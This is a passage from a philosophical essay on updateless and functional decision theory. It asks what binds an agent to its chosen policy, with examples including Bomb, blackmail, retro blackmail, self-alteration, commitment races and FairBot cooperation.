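Here the agent uses her current utilities, u. If she is unsure what her initial credences were, she weights each possibility icᵢ by how likely she now thinks it is. At sixteen, the boy can do as he likes. But once the television viewer has seen the first episode, she judges every strategy by what she wants at that moment, so she watches the second.

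## What makes a decision procedure binding on the agent that runs it

An updateless agent that has seen Omega's coin land tails can still calculate, as a causal decision theorist would, that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing, but it pays anyway. The runner could make a similar calculation at six on a wet morning, and she was free to act on the result, so we need to explain why the updateless agent keeps to its policy.

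Defenders of these theories have offered three explanations of what binds the agent, sometimes without separating them. The agent may apply its rule again when the time comes to make the sacrifice and get the same act as before, so that it has no earlier decision to go back on. It may have altered itself so that it can no longer act differently. Or it may be loyal to what it chose earlier or would have chosen. Hobbes's objection applies directly only to loyalty, but the other two explanations cover fewer agents than they seem to.

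### Applying the same rule again

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who threatens only people he expects to pay. Fiona, who follows their functional decision theory, refuses because he would threaten her if her decision function's output were "pay" but almost certainly wouldn't if it were "refuse". Suppose he has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that someone will pay, and he has made this mistake about Fiona. She still refuses, even though she is holding his letter and knows he was wrong about her.

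She might consider dropping the theory for five minutes, paying as a causal decision theorist would, and then taking it up again. But whether to drop the theory is also a decision, and the theory settles it in the same way, since a decision function that switched to causal reasoning when a letter arrived would bring more letters. For this reason, Yudkowsky and Soares call their theory reflectively stable, as far as they know, in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves.

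Fiona has nothing to cancel, because her refusal today doesn't depend on any earlier refusal. This answers Hobbes for an agent that always uses the rule. It is weaker as a recommendation of the rule, since "never give up this rule" would also pass its own test. A person holding the letter can also wonder whether the rule is good without using the rule to decide.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, describes a case in which an agent might doubt her decision procedure. In this case, called Bomb, a woman must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs her $100. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the woman would take Right, and her predictions were wrong once in a trillion trillion times. The predictor left a note saying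 that she had predicted Right. The woman is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor.

Under functional decision theory, she takes Left. Suppose she would pay up to L dollars to avoid burning to death. Before the prediction, a policy of taking Left costs 10⁻²⁴ × L on average and a policy of taking Right costs about $100, so Left is the better policy if L is below $10²⁶. That is far more money than exists, and people accept risks of death much larger than 10⁻²⁴ when they cross a road to save a dollar. But once she has read the note, taking Left costs her L, while taking Right costs her $100.

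MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that someone who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act that brings her most. In a comment on the essay, Abram Demski, who works on updateless theories, replies that the choice should be judged by the probabilities that set the problem up, which gave the woman who takes Left odds of a trillion trillion to one in favor of doing better. He compares complaining about the bomb to complaining about a sensible bet after the dice have landed.

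The gambler, however, has no choice left to make, because his money is gone whether or not he now thinks the bet was wise. The woman can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has lost but can leave without paying and will never see the casino again, and that gambler needs a reason to pay.

Two other readers of MacAskill's essay reached the same conclusion. They discussed a version in which the predictor simulates the agent looking at a bomb, so someone who sees one can't tell whether he is real or simulated. One reader pointed out that, before opening his eyes, even a selfish person would want to bind himself to take Left. The other replied that the selfish person hadn't actually made a binding commitment, so he could still say it was rational to take Right, and the first reader agreed.

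Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal, makes the point with a smaller sum. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he describes a victim who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim knows that nothing like this will happen to him again. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane to refuse. He has already received the threat, so "not being blackmailed isn't on the table", even if people who refuse may seldom receive threats. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

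Schwarz also questions the claim that functional decision theorists do better. They may do better over a lifetime, because they face fewer threats, but of two people who have already been threatened, the one who pays does better. In another of his cases, a man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and used functional decision theory. If the theory recommended having no children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist, even miserably, so he follows the theory and has children. Fiona can at least defend her way of deciding on the grounds that it keeps threatening letters away from her, whereas this man's makes him miserable and his only defence of it is that his father decided the same way.

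It is also unclear when two processes follow the same rule. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. It may compute something different, or the sign may mean the opposite in that country. He thinks there is no further fact about which algorithm the calculator runs, and so no fact about whether a predictor has run the woman's algorithm. This matters less for her own second thoughts than for the predictor's model of her, but functional decision theory also relies on that model to connect her taking Left with the box being empty.

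*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) offers a practical way around this. An agent first works out which act a causal decision theorist would choose. It then looks for a process elsewhere in the world that matches its own way of deciding, apart from differences in labelling, and checks the match by ordinary methods, such as searching for inputs on which the two disagree. It acts on the match only if doing so has higher expected utility than the causal act, allowing for the chance that the match is false. In the case of the two calculators, the agent only needs to know that they match once someone relabels the signs. If a predictor relies on nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two, the agent has no match to use and takes both boxes.

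The same essay turns Bomb into a story about ransomware. A hacker can lock a company's data, and the company can pay $100 to recover it or refuse and lose it. The hacker also loses if the company refuses, so he attacks only companies he expects to pay. A company with a policy of refusing is therefore almost never attacked, and loses its data only once in a trillion trillion times. In the essay's words, "Critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and the word "rational" doesn't settle which of them is right. This is the old dispute about whether to honour a commitment that is no longer beneficial.

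This description is fair, but it means the company lacks the advantage Fiona seemed to have. If refusing to pay means honouring a commitment, the company's directors can ask who is holding them to it. That question didn't arise for Fiona because she had made no commitment.

### An agent that alters itself

A company that destroyed its own means of paying would no longer have to decide whether to pay. Some agents might be able to change their own decision procedures to similar effect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) asks what a causal decision theorist would do with that ability.

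In one thought experiment, an AI has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher obtains its program, which lets him predict its behaviour perfectly. He has a virus that would cost him and the AI $150 million each, and the AI can deactivate it only by sending him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is confident that the AI will pay. Once he has released it, an AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But if the AI can alter itself before he obtains the program, it makes itself unable to pay. It would even spend money for the chance to do so, because the researcher would then predict that it won't pay and would not release the virus.

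In what Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, the researcher first copies the agent's original program. The agent can then alter itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. He knows this, so he has to predict whether the original program would alter itself.

The causal agent reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the copy, and that nothing it does now can affect what the copy would do. It therefore treats the probability of blackmail, p, as fixed. Its expected loss is $150p million if it makes itself refuse and $100p million if it leaves itself alone, so it declines the alteration whenever p is above zero. If it is certain of being blackmailed, it would pay as much as $49 million to avoid being altered. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus.

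| In millions of dollars | Copy's choice is independent | Copy makes the same choice |
|---|---|---|
| Alters itself to refuse | −150p | 0 |
| Leaves itself alone | −100p | −100 |

An agent that expected the copy to choose as it does would use the right-hand column, alter itself, and lose nothing.

When an agent that follows causal decision theory modifies itself, it adopts whichever decision procedure will have the best effects from then on. The change can affect predictions that people later make by examining the modified agent, but not predictions based on an earlier copy, so the agent has no causal reason to prepare for those.

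Soares and Fallenstein show the same limit with an agent that will be copied and then play a prisoner's dilemma against its copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent alters itself to cooperate, because the copy will inherit the alteration and both will get 2. If it can alter itself only after the copying, it declines, even though its preferences are the same, because it now regards the copy's choice as independent of its own.

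People on LessWrong call the result of such an alteration "Son-of-CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. A discussion connected with *Can you control the past* describes two people, Alice and Bob, who decide to take only one box in Newcomb's problem from now on. If they reach that decision by causal reasoning, they will leave the second box behind only when the prediction was made after they decided.

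Choosing whole policies doesn't remove this limit. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a causal agent that chooses policies will refuse to pay in ordinary blackmail but will still pay in retro blackmail. To refuse in retro blackmail, it has to treat its own choice and the copy's as two results of one computation, as functional decision theory does.

Self-alteration binds any agent that can carry it out, because the altered agent is built to follow the policy. Hobbes's objection therefore does not apply. But the alteration does not make refusing rational, just as Parfit's drug did not make it rational for the man to burn his manuscripts.

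Defenders of functional decision theory sometimes assume, without saying so, that people can bind their later choices. They ask which theory a person would want to adopt before she met any blackmailers, and answer that she would do best with functional decision theory. Their answer depends on her decision to adopt the theory fixing what she will do later. A causal decision theorist who could bind herself this way would also do so, at least to guard against later predictions. If nobody can, a person who decided last year to follow functional decision theory is free to drop it when a blackmail letter comes.

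The defender can reply that his theory doesn't require the recipient to have adopted it earlier. According to the theory, she should refuse when the letter arrives, whether or not she actually does. That reply is consistent, and it returns him to Fiona's case. But he can no longer persuade a doubter who has the letter by telling her how much better off she would have been as someone who refuses, since she can agree with him and still pay.

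### Loyalty to an earlier self

The commitment theory that Schmied proposed in 2026, as a companion to ordinary decision theory, requires people to have some power to bind themselves, and he thinks they do. He invites his readers to make "the great commitment", which is to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed themselves to doing. He calls making this commitment tautologically good. As evidence that people can bind themselves, he observes that someone who tells herself to get up early may get up because of it, even if she doesn't feel like it in the morning. This example does not explain how telling herself to get up has that effect.

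His version of Bomb replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that would take hours to clean up. A man who has made the great commitment sees a live bomb in Left. He works out that his earlier self would have accepted a one in a trillion trillion risk of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. He weeps, lunges for Right, and stops with his hand inches away. He tells himself that bad luck doesn't entitle him to betray his past self. An hour later he takes Left and dies.

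This man is bound in several ways. His hand stops short of the box, as if he were built that way. He also thinks he would hate himself for taking Right, which is an incentive, though surely a small one compared with burning alive. Only the thought that taking Right would be a betrayal gives him a reason that doesn't depend on his makeup or his feelings. But he can only betray someone who has a claim on him, and the only candidate is his earlier self.

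The man's earlier self might well have released him on seeing the bomb. Schmied could answer that the earlier self had this case in mind and would have ruled out release in advance, because a commitment with an exception for visible bombs is useless against a predictor who considers what the man would do on seeing one. But the man at the boxes has inherited whatever authority his earlier self had. If that included the authority to rule out release, there must be some reason he can't now overrule that decision, and the benefits of being unable to overrule it don't explain why he can't.

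The great commitment is also vague enough that the man could escape it. Schmied admits that it isn't yet clear what it means for something to have been good to commit to, and leaves the details for later. Whoever works out those details decides what the commitment covers. If the man works them out in front of the bomb, he can conclude that the commitment never covered cases like his, which is hard to tell apart from releasing himself from it.

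MacAskill prefers to assess acts and people separately. On the view MacAskill calls global causal decision theory, the right act is the one with the best effects, and the right sort of person to be is likewise the one with the best effects. Paying the blackmailer may be the right act even though the right sort of person would refuse. Schmied objects that this fails in situations nobody foresaw. Suppose Omega's coin is bound to land tails. Once someone knows that it has landed tails, no disposition of hers could have won the $10,000, so the theory gives her no reason to be disposed to pay. The great commitment covers the case because it requires her to work out afresh what she would have committed to.

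Schmied writes that his own proposal isn't his preferred view, that it ultimately fails, and that the LessWrong theorists are much closer to the truth. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he presents it as a starting point and says that the full view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, which he then defends. So he doesn't think loyalty is the real reason to take Left, but offers it to people who find the other reasons absurd.

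Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, objects to conceding that people should force their later selves to be irrational before anyone has ruled out a better account, on which people do what is rational at all times. Schmied replies that one could instead speak of two facets of rationality. But then one facet would favour Left and the other Right, and the man in front of the bomb would still have to choose a box.

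### Binding oneself too early

Suppose an agent could bind itself completely. It would then have to live with whatever it believed at the time.

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, by Demski, shows how hard it is to decide when an agent should choose its policy. His agent uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly, uses the rough probabilities to choose a policy, and then lets the inductor continue. The policy determines how the agent will use the later, better probabilities.

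Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, Omega checks whether some remote digit of π is odd or even. An agent that chooses its policy after a minute, before it can have computed the digit, will choose to pay. If the digit takes only thirty seconds to compute, the agent has to choose sooner to get the same result, with worse beliefs about everything else. Demski accepts that this is a real trade-off. An agent that wants to pay even when the digit is easy to compute has to take seriously possibilities that a little more thought would have shown to be crazy. Demski calls the method "a dirty trick" and knows of no principled way to decide how long the agent should think before choosing.

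In one of his cases, an agent's maker examined its program and ran it only because the agent would predictably plant flowers. Planting flowers is bad for the agent, but less bad than never having existed. That comparison counts in favour of planting only if the agent chooses its policy before it has worked out that it exists.

An agent doesn't have to set aside everything it learns. Its policy can ignore a few facts, such as how Omega's coin landed, and still use the rest. An updateless agent can even decide at the outset to respond to all evidence as other agents do, but it can't later change its mind about which way of responding was best. One reader of Demski's post suggested using human intuitions to decide which information to set aside. The reader warned that an agent may give up control to beings that don't exist if it sets aside too much, and may miss chances to cooperate if it sets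 aside too little.

The timing problem is worse when other agents are involved. For example, two drivers are heading toward each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The first number in each cell is what the driver named on the left gets.

| | Bea swerves | Bea goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose Ann can bind herself to go straight, and thinks that Bea will see this and swerve with probability q. Her expected payoff from binding herself is 3q − 10(1 − q), or 13q − 10. Suppose she also expects that if she waits, Bea will bind herself first and Ann will get 1. Ann then does better to bind herself whenever q is above 11/13, or about 0.85. If she quickly estimates q at 0.9, she will bind herself, and if Bea makes the same estimate and binds herself at the same moment, they will crash.

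Either driver could have avoided this by looking first. But a driver who is known to look first and give way invites the other to commit, so both have a reason to commit before they learn anything. Writers on LessWrong call this a commitment race. The race rewards haste, and the agents best able to bind themselves can do the most damage if their estimates are wrong.

If Ann finds that Bea has bound herself to go straight, she could go straight too with probability r instead of always swerving. Bea's commitment is then worth 3(1 − r) − 10r, or 3 − 13r, which is less than the 2 she would get if both swerved, so long as r is above 1/13. An 8 per cent chance is therefore enough to deter Bea, though it lowers what Ann can expect if Bea does commit herself from 1 to 0.12. The policy works only if Bea took it into account before committing herself; otherwise Ann risks a crash without deterring her.

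The runner's decision on Sunday had the opposite weakness. She could drop it too easily, although this also left her free to drop it for a good reason, such as finding ice on the road.

### Carried out, checked and justified

A procedure may bind an agent in three senses: the agent will carry it out, others can verify that the agent will do so, or the agent has reason to follow it. Any of these can hold without the others.

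*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) concerns programs that can read each other's code before they play a prisoner's dilemma. One program, FairBot, searches for a proof up to a certain length that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two FairBots can cooperate this way. No program can defect against FairBot and have FairBot cooperate, though a causal decision theorist might say that each FairBot would do better to defect, since neither program's output affects the other's. The arrangement doesn't require FairBot to have a reason to keep its side, as long as its code runs as written and its opponent can read it.

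Parfit's hitchhiker also needs the driver to trust that he will pay, but the driver has no code to read and has to judge him some other way. A man who pays his debts out of habit gets the ride as surely as one with a theory about why he should. Barnett defends policies that ignore some of the agent's observations partly because an agent that has to give reliable assurances does better if later information can't change its choice.

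In retro blackmail, the researcher examines the agent's original program before deciding whether to release the virus, so being able to carry out a refusal isn't enough to stop him. An agent that altered itself through some freak accident would certainly refuse to pay, but he would still release the virus because nothing in the original code led him to expect the refusal.

| Case | What secures the benefit | What is left to decide afterwards |
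|---|---|---|
| Running every morning | getting up | whether to get up, if she thinks about it |
| Two FairBots | code that each can read | nothing |
| The hitchhiker | a driver who can tell that the man will pay | whether to pay |
| The toxin | a scanner that finds the intention | whether to drink |
| Retro blackmail | an original program that leads to refusal | whether to pay, if the researcher errs |
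| Bomb | a predictor who expects Left | whether to take Left, if she errs |

By the time the hitchhiker reaches the cash machine, or the man picks up the vial, someone has already checked whether he intended to follow through. If he is built to follow through, nothing more needs explaining. If he can stop and think, he needs a reason to follow through, and that reason has to include the benefit he has already received. Gauthier thought a past benefit could be part of such a reason.

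The woman in Bomb can't appeal even to that. Her policy hasn't actually benefited her, and taking Left will kill her. Any reason she has to take Left must come from what would have happened if the predictor had been right about her.
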